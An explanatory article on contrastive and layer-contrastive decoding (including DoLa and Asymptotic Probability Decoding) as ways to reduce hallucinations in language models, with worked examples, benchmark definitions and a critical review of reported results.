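# Contrastive and layer-contrastive decoding for factuality in language models

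## How a model picks its next word, and what subtracting one prediction from another does

Contrastive decoding is a method for choosing the words that a language model writes. At each step the model gives every possible next word a score, and the program running it ordinarily picks one of the likeliest. Contrastive decoding adds a second set of scores from a weaker source and favours words that score much higher in the stronger set than in the weaker one. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method to reduce dull and repetitive text. Later work applied it to fluent but false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. The basic method needs no further training and no outside source of facts, which makes the reported gains in truthfulness attractive. The gains are also a little odd, because neither set of scores labels which words are true.

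### Tokens, scores and layers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. (In the models that Li and colleagues used, "unicorn" is "unic" followed by "orn".) For the text so far it computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which may run to more than 100,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

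Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Subtracting one model's logits from another's therefore amounts to dividing probabilities, which is most of the mathematics behind contrastive decoding.

A decoding method then picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after removing the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. A temperature setting, which divides the logits before the softmax, sharpens or flattens the distribution. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive loops, and sampling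 can drift off topic as unlikely tokens accumulate. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, say that sampling is usually used for open-ended prose and greedy decoding for reasoning problems, where one bad draw can spoil the answer. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation, so a wrong name early in a sentence affects everything after it.

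To compute the logits, the model first converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. LLaMA-7B, which appears often in this literature, has 32 layers. The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state. Ordinarily only the last hidden state goes to the output head, the component that converts a vector into logits, but a researcher can apply the head to an earlier hidden state and get the probabilities as though the model had ended there. This is called early-layer readout, early exit or the logit lens. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses such a readout as the weaker prediction. It attributes the readout's success to residual connections, which make hidden states change gradually because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. However, training fits the head to the last layer, so a poor readout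 from layer 10 may mean either that the information is absent there or that it is present but the head cannot yet decode it.

### The rule

The stronger source is the expert, and the source that the method subtracts is the amateur. Let p_E(t) and p_A(t) be the probabilities that they give to token t. In the general form, which O'Brien and Lewis use, contrastive decoding has two steps:

1. Keep only the tokens for which p_E(t) ≥ α × (the probability of the expert's top token).
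2. Among these, choose the token with the highest value of (1 + β) log p_E(t) − β log p_A(t).

Here α sets the plausibility limit and β is the contrast strength. Notation varies between papers, and some swap the two letters. O'Brien and Lewis mostly set α to 0.1 and β to 0.5. They subtract logits instead of the log-probabilities in the formula above. This doesn't change the ranking, because each model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by the same amount for every token. Instead of taking the token with the top score, a program can apply a softmax to the scores and sample from the result.

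Undoing the logarithm gives a more readable version of the second step. The score of a token is

p_E(t) × (p_E(t) / p_A(t))^β.

At β = 0, only the expert's probabilities affect the ranking. As β grows, the ratio counts for more, and in the limit, it alone determines the ranking. This limiting case is equivalent to ranking by log p_E(t) − log p_A(t), the form Li and colleagues originally proposed. In their version, a token with barely a tenth of the top token's probability passes the cutoff, and the two are then ranked by the ratio alone.

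Without the limit, the original form fails in two ways, and Li and colleagues give an example of each. It can score a nonsensical token too high. In one of their prompts, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the amateur gave it far less, so the ratio was nearly 40,000, higher than that of every sensible continuation. It can also score a good token too low when the choice is easy. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so its ratio is almost exactly 1 and bad continuations outscore it. The limit removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate. With α at 0.1, any token to which the expert gives a probability above about 0.91 is the only candidate, because all the others together have less than a tenth of its probability.

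### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. The answer is Olympia, but Seattle is better known. Chuang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their method, but the figures here are invented.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Expert probability at least 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | yes |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | yes |
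| Tacoma | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | no |

Greedy decoding from the expert gives Seattle, which is wrong. With α = 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 0.50, or 0.05. This excludes Tacoma, which has by far the highest ratio. Olympia has the higher ratio of the two remaining cities, so it wins. With a milder contrast of β = 0.5, Seattle scores 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 and Olympia scores 0.40 × 2 = 0.80, so Olympia still wins. Olympia overtakes Seattle once β passes about 0.16. The cut-off starts to affect the choice at β = 1, where Tacoma would otherwise tie with Olympia. At higher values of β, Tacoma would win without the cut-off.

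If the Seattle and Olympia figures are swapped in both models, the expert gives Olympia 0.50 and Seattle 0.40, and the amateur gives Olympia 0.50 and Seattle 0.10. Greedy decoding correctly answers Olympia, but contrastive decoding answers Seattle, because the ratio of expert to amateur probability is 4 for Seattle and 1 for Olympia. This can happen whenever a fact is easy enough for the amateur to predict it too. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency "obvious blindness". In the paper's example, both models predict "Bees", the obvious answer, but only the expert also gives weight to "Invertebrates", so the subtraction ranks "Invertebrates" first.

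The rule scores tokens by the difference between two predictions and doesn't check whether they are true. Whether it helps depends on how often the tokens to which the expert gives a higher probability than the amateur does are true. This has to be measured, and may vary with the amateur and the task.

### What the tests measure

Much of the evidence comes from *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to draw out popular misconceptions, such as those about smashing a mirror or cracking your knuckles a lot. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are common in the training text, so a model that imitates the text better may give them more often. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. They tried their first batch of questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left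 437. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on GPT-3. A high score therefore shows that a model resists misconceptions, and is only indirect evidence that it knows many facts.

In the multiple-choice form the model writes nothing. A program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each reference answer, or the contrasted scores if it is testing a contrastive method, and compares the totals. Three measures are standard, and *TruthfulQA* studies as recent as *TRACESTEER* (2026) still report all of them:

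- MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one. In the usual set-up, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes, there are four or five options and one of them is true.
- MC2 is the share of total probability that falls on the true answers, after the program has rescaled the probabilities of all the listed answers to add up to 1.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that outscore the best false one, averaged over questions.

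Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities 0.40 and 0.10, and two false ones, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20. It counts as a success under MC1. MC2 is 0.50, and MC3 is also 0.50, since only one of the true answers beats 0.30. Squaring all four numbers and rescaling them to sum to 1 preserves their order, so MC1 and MC3 do not change, but MC2 rises to 0.57. *CHAIR* (2025) multiplies its scores by 300 before computing MC2 and notes that this does not affect the rank-based measures. A contrasted score is not a log-probability and has no natural scale, so a gain in MC2 alone is weak evidence that a method favours the truth.

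Another weakness of the multiple-choice form is that patterns in the options can give away the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree can use these patterns to reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators replied with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Their post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, finds that models' scores on the two versions are very highly correlated. This correlation gives some reassurance about how models rank, but less about a decoding method that changes how a model scores the options.

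In the generated form, the model writes a sentence or so, and a judge marks it separately for truth and informativeness. The judge was originally a person, but Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 for the job, which agreed with human verdicts on truth 90 to 96% of the time. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that only ever said "No comment" would score 100% for truth. For this reason, answers are also marked for informativeness, and a combined score counts those that are both true and informative. In Chuang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B with ordinary decoding, 62.5% of answers were true and 69.0% were informative, but only 31.7% were both, because many of the true answers were refusals.

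FACTOR tests longer passages. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) took real documents, cut each one before some sentence, and had a language model write three false variants of that sentence with as few changes as possible. For example, a variant of "He became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985" might change the year to 1987. The tested model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, so guessing would score 25%. There are 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert question-answering. Since the variants share most of their words with the original, many of the tokens in the average are unrelated to the fact being tested.

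*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures factual accuracy in free-form writing. It breaks biographies written by a model into short statements, each carrying a single piece of information, and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. The measure leaves out biographies that a model declines to write and does not reward completeness, so a method can raise its score by making a model say less.

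GSM8K is the main test of reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected its 8,500 grade-school word problems from human writers for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and answers are scored only on the final result. The problems require little beyond everyday knowledge, so a decoding method that improves performance on them is probably doing something other than bringing out facts.

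### Three kinds of factual error

When a model wrongly answers "Seattle", the error could have any of three causes, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The fact may be missing because the model's weights don't connect Olympia with the state government. The weights may contain the connection, but this particular question fails to bring it out, so "Olympia" gets hardly any probability; this is called a retrieval failure. Or the model may have a wrong preference among likely tokens, with "Olympia" ranked below "Seattle", as in the table above.

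In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate missing facts from errors that a model makes despite holding the answer, and find that such errors are common across models and datasets. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer plain questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Missing facts are a bigger problem in smaller models. Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Early work on contrastive decoding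 used LLaMA models from 2023, so missing facts probably caused a larger share of those models' errors than they would in a frontier model.

Retrieval failures can persist over many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models, using about 1,700 questions, and trained a classifier on the models' hidden states to identify correct answers. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

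A model can prefer a wrong answer even when it ranks the correct one highly. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama 3 8B put the correct answer first on only 17.2% of questions drawn from the database DBpedia, but had it among the top five tokens on 57.9%. The paper treats the gap as stored knowledge that the model does not express, but a top-five ranking alone doesn't show that the model knows the answer. A model that merely listed cities in Washington State might well include Olympia in its top five without knowing that it is the capital.

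Contrastive decoding works best when the model ranks a wrong token above the right one but the right one is already a likely candidate, because a small change in scores can then reverse their order. If the model lacks the fact, reordering tokens can produce the right answer only by luck. It is disputed whether the method helps when the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it, because the plausibility limit excludes any token to which the expert assigns too low a probability, however strongly the ratio favours it.

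There are four main views of why contrast might make answers more truthful. The first is that subtracting a small model's prediction from a large model's approximates the prediction of a still larger model, which would know more. The second is that a model's late layers add the facts, so subtracting an early layer's prediction gives those facts more weight. The third is that if the amateur, the model whose prediction is subtracted, is deliberately induced to hallucinate, the subtraction should cancel the errors it exaggerates. The fourth, sceptical view is that the gains have little to do with facts and come from narrower sampling and shifted thresholds.

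## View one: subtracting a small model approximates a larger one

When models in the same family are trained on the same text, their predictions change fairly steadily as model size increases. On the first view, contrastive decoding uses this regularity to approximate a larger model. Subtracting a small model's scores from a large model's gives the direction of the change, and adding more of that difference to the large model's scores should move them towards those of an even larger model.

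### The original method

Li and colleagues wanted to make text less repetitive and did not measure its factual accuracy. They assumed that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drift, are worse in small ones, so a small model's predictions show what to avoid. They paired OPT-13B and OPT-6.7B each with the 125-million-parameter OPT model, and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small (about 100 million). Each pair was given the first 32 words of a news article, a Wikipedia article or a story, and generated 256 more tokens.

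They chose tokens by beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps those with the best total scores, here the top five. At each step they ranked the plausible tokens by the ratio alone, as in the original form of the rule. The amateur received only the last token of the prompt, so the two models differed in input as well as size. Giving the amateur the whole prompt made the text slightly worse.

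On average, crowd workers preferred the contrastive text to nucleus-sampled text 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The contrastive text also scored higher on automatic measures. For OPT-13B on Wikipedia prompts, the similarity between prompt and continuation was 0.69, against 0.55 for nucleus sampling. Factual accuracy comes up mainly in one example, where the expert's most likely words repeat "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" but contrastive decoding picks "1961", a correct continuation to which the expert gave a probability of only 0.1.

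A good amateur must be weak but make errors similar to the expert's. Within the GPT-2 family, the best pair was the largest expert with the smallest amateur. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is far weaker than GPT-2 small but did badly as an amateur. Li and colleagues attribute this to its mistakes not highlighting the expert's. They also found that subtracting a smaller summarization model gave worse summaries than ordinary beam search. They think this is because both models' likeliest summaries are already good, so the amateur has few distinctive faults to subtract.

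### Contrast as extrapolation

Chang and colleagues turned the intuition about size into a theorem. They write the contrastive logit of a token as

L_CD = L_E − L_A / T,

where L_E and L_A are the expert's and amateur's logits and T is the amateur's temperature. This is the rule from the previous section in another notation, with T = 1 + 1/β. A contrast strength of β = 0.5 corresponds to T = 3, and β = 1 to T = 2.

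The theorem assumes that T is greater than 1 and that, in any given context, each token's logit lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. In symbols, L = a + bx, where x is the log of the model's size, and a and b can differ from token to token. Let x_E and x_A be the log sizes of the expert and the amateur. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Substitute the lines into the rule: L_CD = (a + b x_E) − (a + b x_A)/T.
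2. Collect terms: L_CD = (1 − 1/T) a + b (x_E − x_A/T).
3. Take out the factor (1 − 1/T): L_CD = (1 − 1/T) × [a + b (T x_E − x_A)/(T − 1)].
4. The bracket is the height of the token's line at x_H = (T x_E − x_A)/(T − 1), so it is the logit that a model of that log size would give. Undoing the logarithm gives the size itself, s_H = (s_E^T / s_A)^(1/(T − 1)).

Neither a nor b appears in x_H, so the size is the same for every token, and the contrastive logits together describe a single hypothetical model. The factor (1 − 1/T) flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

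With an expert of 7 billion parameters, an amateur of 70 million and T = 2, the formula gives a hypothetical model of (7 × 10⁹)² / (7 × 10⁷) = 7 × 10¹¹, or 700 billion, parameters. That is 100 times the size of the expert, which is itself 100 times the size of the amateur. The hypothetical model would have 70 billion parameters at T = 3 and 70 trillion at T = 1.5.

The method extends the lines to 700 billion parameters. If the lines are straight, the contrastive ranking matches that of a 700-billion-parameter model of the same family. Even then, the pair wouldn't necessarily perform like that model, because the subtraction adds no parameters or training text, and the plausibility limit still confines the choice to tokens to which the 7-billion-parameter expert assigns high probability.

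The theorem also doesn't cover the original contrastive decoding experiments. Li and colleagues set T to 1 for OPT, which makes the hypothetical size infinite, and only the slope of each line affects the ranking. For GPT-2 they set T to 0.5, which gives the negative of the logit of a model with about 7 million parameters, smaller than the amateur. The rule therefore picks the plausible token with the lowest logit under that model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain why low temperatures help in some creative writing.

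This view does explain some of the method's behaviour. A wider size gap between the two models makes the hypothetical model larger and the amateur less likely to get easy questions right. The view also explains why the two models should share training data. If the amateur's training text mentioned Biden much more often than Trump, and the expert's did not, the subtraction would favour Trump even in a sentence about who was president after 2020.

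### When the obvious answer loses

Linear extrapolation has no upper limit, which causes the "obvious blindness" described in the previous section. In Chang and colleagues' example, the question is which animals can fly without a backbone, and the prompt includes the facts that invertebrates lack a backbone and that bees are flying invertebrates. The following invented logits show how the extrapolation goes wrong.

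| Token | 70M amateur | 7B expert | Line extended to 700B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Invertebrates | 2 | 9 | 16 |

The expert's logit for "Bees" is two higher than its logit for "Invertebrates", which makes "Bees" about seven times as probable. Both pass a plausibility limit of 0.1. At T = 2 the contrastive scores are 11 − 5 = 6 for "Bees" and 9 − 1 = 8 for "Invertebrates", half the values in the last column. "Invertebrates" therefore scores higher, although it is the worse answer, since many invertebrates can't fly. The amateur already gives "Bees" a high score, which leaves little room for it to rise. The score for "Invertebrates" rises steeply from a low start, and the method assumes that the rise will continue.

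In this example, any T above 4 restores "Bees", because it shortens the extrapolation. Chang and colleagues suggest this is why the best temperature varies between tasks. They also plotted the probability of each token in the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden". At T = 1, the contrastive probability of the expert's top token was close to zero at every position, because the amateur could predict the phrase too.

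### Fitting curves instead of lines

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Asymptotic Probability Decoding (APD), extrapolates with curves that level off. Many model families include sizes between the amateur and the expert, and APD uses their predictions as extra points. It works with probabilities instead of logits, and describes a token whose probability falls with size by

p(x) = p_∞ + h × exp(−max(0, k(x − d))).

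Here x is again log size, and p_∞ is the probability an infinitely large model would give. The other parameters set the curve's height (h), how fast it decays (k) and where the decay begins (d). For a token whose probability rises with size, the method fits the same curve to 1 − p.

Fitting a curve to every candidate token during generation would mean running the whole family of models at each step. APD avoids this by retraining the amateur beforehand. During training, the ordinary contrast between expert and amateur gives an estimate of p_∞. A small neural network takes this estimate and the probabilities from all the models, and returns h, k and d. If the estimate is poor, no curve of this shape passes close to the observed points, and training adjusts the amateur to reduce the mismatch. One penalty stops the curve from overshooting the expert's probability, and another keeps the amateur's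 logits near their original values. Contrastive decoding with the retrained amateur then takes the same amount of computation as before. Chang and colleagues used seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), five OPT models, and a million lines of Wikipedia.

The first test of APD used FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that compares a model's continuations of 16,000 sentences, half of them factual and half not, with relevant Wikipedia pages. One measure is the share of named entities that don't appear in those pages. In one matched setting, APD lowered this share from 42.2% under ordinary contrastive decoding to 41.1% for Pythia 6.9B, and from 38.2% to 34.1% for OPT-6.7B. The share of sentences that the pages support rose by about one percentage point for each model, to 4.5% for Pythia and 8.9% for OPT. Human raters saw little difference on 150 prompts, giving APD 2.07 out of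 5 for factuality and contrastive decoding 2.00. The ratings of the two workers assigned to each text correlated at only 0.39.

On the same benchmark, the benefit of ordinary contrastive decoding depends on the model family. For OPT, sampling without contrast produced a lower share of unsupported entities (34.3%) than contrastive decoding did, but the text was less varied. At equal variety, contrastive decoding had an advantage over nucleus sampling, though a much smaller one for OPT than for Pythia. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that linear extrapolation across model sizes fits OPT less well.

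### Against a real larger model

The question-answering tests are a more direct check because they include an actual larger model. The table gives perplexity on the correct answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, so lower is better, and a value of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. QASC and ARC contain science questions, and the other two datasets cover common sense and social situations.

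| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | APD | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC with facts in the prompt | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 |

The two QASC rows fit the account of obvious blindness. When the prompt includes the relevant facts, the question is easy enough for the amateur, and contrastive decoding gains almost nothing while APD gains a good deal. When the prompt contains only the question, contrastive decoding helps and APD has no advantage over it. APD is significantly better than contrastive decoding on LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA and QASC with facts, but not on the other three rows.

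With OPT models, APD loses its advantage on more datasets. Ordinary contrastive decoding has lower perplexity than APD on CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and two reading-comprehension datasets, and both methods do slightly worse than the unmodified expert on LAMBADA. OPT-13B has higher perplexity than OPT-6.7B on everything except LAMBADA and the reading-comprehension datasets, so there is little reason to expect that extrapolating towards a larger model would improve results on the other tasks.

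The comparison with Pythia 12B fits the extrapolation theory poorly. Contrastive decoding does worse than the real 12B model on four of the six rows, even though any T below about 9 corresponds to a hypothetical model larger than 12B for this pair of models. If the best T on those tasks was above about 9, the best results came from hardly any extrapolation. CommonsenseQA is puzzling for the opposite reason, since contrast lowers perplexity about nine times as much as moving to the 12B model does. Accuracy, which compares the right answer only with the listed wrong ones, rises much less, from 65.8% to 67.1%. Contrast may therefore have raised the probability of the right answer mainly relative to tokens that were not among the options.

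These results also come from a favourable set-up. Chang and colleagues chose the best T for each task using the test questions themselves. They dropped questions whose correct answer fell outside the expert's top 20 tokens, and repeated the filtering with the 12B model, so the two models may not have faced identical questions. Because of the filter, the tests cover only re-ranking and can't show whether extrapolation brings out a fact that the expert ranks far down its list.

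### Are the lines straight?

Chang and colleagues' ablations give mixed support to the idea of extrapolation. Fitting the curves to logits worked less well than fitting them to probabilities, which is evidence against simple trends in logits. But a version of APD that fits the curves directly to the models' probabilities, without retraining the amateur, gained little or nothing over the unmodified expert. On LAMBADA, its perplexity was 2.28, against the expert's 2.26. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the individual curves, which retraining should smooth out. Another possibility is that retraining improves the amateur in some way that has little to do with predicting a larger model.

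Later work allows a sharper test of whether logits are linear in log size. If they all are, the loss on the correct token (its negative log-probability) must be a convex function of log size. As models grow, it can fall fast and then slow down, but it can't stay flat and then drop. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters and followed the loss on individual tokens. They describe each token's loss with a sigmoid, which has a plateau, a fairly sudden drop and another plateau. The average falls smoothly because different tokens drop at different sizes. They offer the sigmoid as a simple summary of noisy data, not an exact law, but its initial plateau is inconsistent with linear logits.

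Steps of this kind would make the extrapolation wrong in two ways. If the step lies between the amateur and the expert, the extrapolated line keeps rising after the token's actual value has levelled off. If it lies beyond the expert, neither model shows any sign of it, so the contrast can't predict it. For example, a fact that a model family learns only at 50 billion parameters might leave no trace in the difference between its 7-billion-parameter and 70-million-parameter models.

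Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found that Pythia's predictions of some tokens improve abruptly at one model size, but its predictions of most tokens improve at several, which would bring them closer to a line. They had only one training run per size, so some of the jumps could be noise. The largest model they tested, with 6.4 billion parameters outside its embeddings, departed from the trend in average loss that the six smaller ones followed. Chang and colleagues used this size of Pythia as their expert.

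Averages over many facts look smoother as model size changes. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) asked 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics. Within each family, the quality of the references rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, with a floor and a ceiling. If logits changed linearly with log size, a single probability would follow a similar S-shaped curve, so this result mildly supports the theorem. However, an average can be smooth even when the individual facts are not.

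There is better evidence that the direction from small to large models is useful. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, reversed the contrast and generated text that small OPT models favour more than large ones do. The text was grammatical but full of hallucinations. They also found that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, which is roughly the condition for extrapolating along a model family.

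Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) report in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* that models of different sizes predict frequent words about equally well, but larger models predict rare words better. Contrast therefore tends to bias the output toward rare words, which helps when the answer is an obscure name but hurts when it is a common word such as "Bees".

The original *TruthfulQA* results showed that larger models are not always more truthful. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia on that benchmark and ten others, and also found cases where performance falls with size and further training. For a model family with that pattern, accurately imitating a larger model should lower the *TruthfulQA* score, so a gain would need another explanation.

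### Shared errors as an alternative

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the benefit of contrast without assuming a straight-line trend, by comparing each model's logits with those of an imaginary ideal model. Suppose that the expert's errors have a typical size of ε and the amateur's are k times as large. With contrast strength β, the error of the contrastive logit is (1 + β) times the expert's error minus β times the amateur's. If the two models err in exactly the same pattern, most of this cancels, leaving an error of (1 − β(k − 1))ε. If their errors are independent, the subtraction adds the amateur's noise to the expert's error, which is already enlarged by a factor of 1 + β.

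For β = 0.5 and k = 2, the typical error falls to half of ε in the first case and rises to about 1.8ε in the second. At these settings, contrast helps only if the correlation between the errors exceeds 0.75. This explains the preference for amateurs from the same family and the failure of the trigram model. It is also compatible with the theorem, because if all logits follow straight lines towards an ideal model of some larger size, the amateur's error is the same multiple of the expert's for every token, which is the perfect correlation that Tao and colleagues describe. The account by Tao and colleagues is more general, because models can share errors without following straight lines, but it is less useful for choosing an amateur, because the ideal logits can't be observed.

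Early work on machine translation shows that a smaller model doesn't always make the errors that would be useful to subtract. In *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024) looked for translations detached from the source sentence and scored quality across 21 language pairs with COMET, an automatic measure. Their 1.2-billion-parameter expert scored 54.4 on the sentences where it hallucinated. Subtracting a 418-million-parameter model from the same family left that score at 54.2 and lowered the score on all the other sentences from 80.8 to 71.8. By Chang and colleagues' formula, that setting should have approximated a model of about 28 billion parameters.

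An amateur the same size as the expert worked much better once Waldendorf and colleagues cut off most of its access to the source sentence. The score on hallucinated sentences rose to 65.4, while the score on other sentences fell by only 2.6 points. The smaller amateur worked better when they reduced the contrast wherever the expert was confident, but the score on hallucinated sentences was still only 57.8.

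## View two: late layers add the facts, so subtract an early layer

The amateur can be a less finished version of the expert itself, with its prediction read out from an early layer. On the second view, much of what the later layers add is factual knowledge, so subtracting the early prediction gives that knowledge more weight. Chuang and colleagues turned this idea into DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers). Its amateur shares the expert's training data and vocabulary, and it adds little computation because the model computes its early layers anyway.

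### What changes in the late layers

The case for DoLa starts from earlier research on what different layers do. Studies of BERT, an older language model, found grammatical information mainly in the early layers and meaning in the later ones. Other researchers changed single facts in a model by editing a few of its components, which suggested that facts are stored in particular parts of the model. Chuang and colleagues infer that predictions should become more factual from earlier to later layers. In their illustration of the Washington State example, Seattle has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically, while Olympia's probability rises in the later layers.

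One test of this pattern used LLaMA-7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For each token of the answer, it measured how far the readouts from even-numbered layers were from the final prediction. The distance stayed large into the last few layers for the name Wole Soyinka and the year 1986. For "was", "the" and phrases copied from the question, it became very small from the middle layers onward. The predictions for these easy words had apparently settled by the middle layers, while those for the name and year were still changing near the last layer.

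Because a single sentence is weak evidence, they also ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked the names, and recorded which layer's readout was furthest from the final prediction for each token. Layer 0, the word embeddings before any processing, was furthest for 36% of tokens in names and 76% of other tokens. A layer between 22 and 30 was furthest for 58% of tokens in names and 22% of other tokens.

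This check is somewhat noisy, as Chuang and colleagues point out. The model read the real article rather than its own output, so it may have predicted an ordinary word where the article had a name, or the reverse. Names are also an imperfect stand-in for facts, because the model can copy a surname from earlier in the article.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) independently supports this observation. The study traced predictions through four models, using a small trained converter at each layer to make the early readouts more reliable. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When a factual answer ran to several tokens, its first token appeared around layer 25. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options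 rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the later layers determined which one ranked first. This is close to what DoLa assumes about Seattle and Olympia.

Other results from the same experiments fit less well. At the first layer of Pythia, more than three-quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language. An amateur taken from that layer mostly predicts words like "the", so subtracting it penalises common words in general and has little to do with popular misconceptions. When the model answered correctly, single-token answers also appeared fairly early, around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. An amateur from a later layer may already favour the right answer, in which case subtracting it works against that answer. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that models store facts in their middle layers. The late layers may therefore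 be bringing facts to the output rather than adding them, though DoLa could work in either case.

### How DoLa chooses a token

For each new token, DoLa goes through five steps:

1. Run the model once, and apply the output head to the final hidden state and to the hidden state of each candidate layer. This gives one set of probabilities, q_N, for the final layer and one, q_j, for each candidate layer j.
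2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between q_N and each q_j.
3. Take the candidate with the largest divergence as the premature layer, M.
4. Apply the plausibility limit to the final layer's probabilities, with α = 0.1.
5. Score each remaining token by log q_N(t) − log q_M(t), and apply a softmax to the scores.

The last two steps are the same as in original contrastive decoding. The choice of amateur is new, and it can change from one token to the next.

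The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities, P and Q, differ. It compares each of them with their average, R = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/R(t)) + ½ Σ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/R(t)).

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when no token has positive probability in both.

Here is the Washington State example again, with invented figures for two candidate layers. Each "other" token is unlikely, and its fraction of the total "other" probability is the same at every layer.

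| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All others together | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from final layer | 0.096 | 0.012 | 0 |

For layer 16, the averages are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Seattle contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both layers. The first sum is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.188 − 0.092 = 0.096. The second sum is the same, so the divergence is also 0.096. This is eight times the divergence for layer 24, so DoLa subtracts layer 16. Seattle's ratio is 1 and Olympia's is 4, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 20% and 80%. If DoLa had subtracted layer 24 instead, Olympia would still have ranked first, but with a probability of only 57%.

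Chuang and colleagues choose the most divergent layer because the model's output changes a lot after it, which makes it more likely that later layers added facts the early layer lacked. However, the divergence measures only the size of the change. It would be the same if Seattle and Olympia swapped places in the table, and the subtraction would then favour Seattle.

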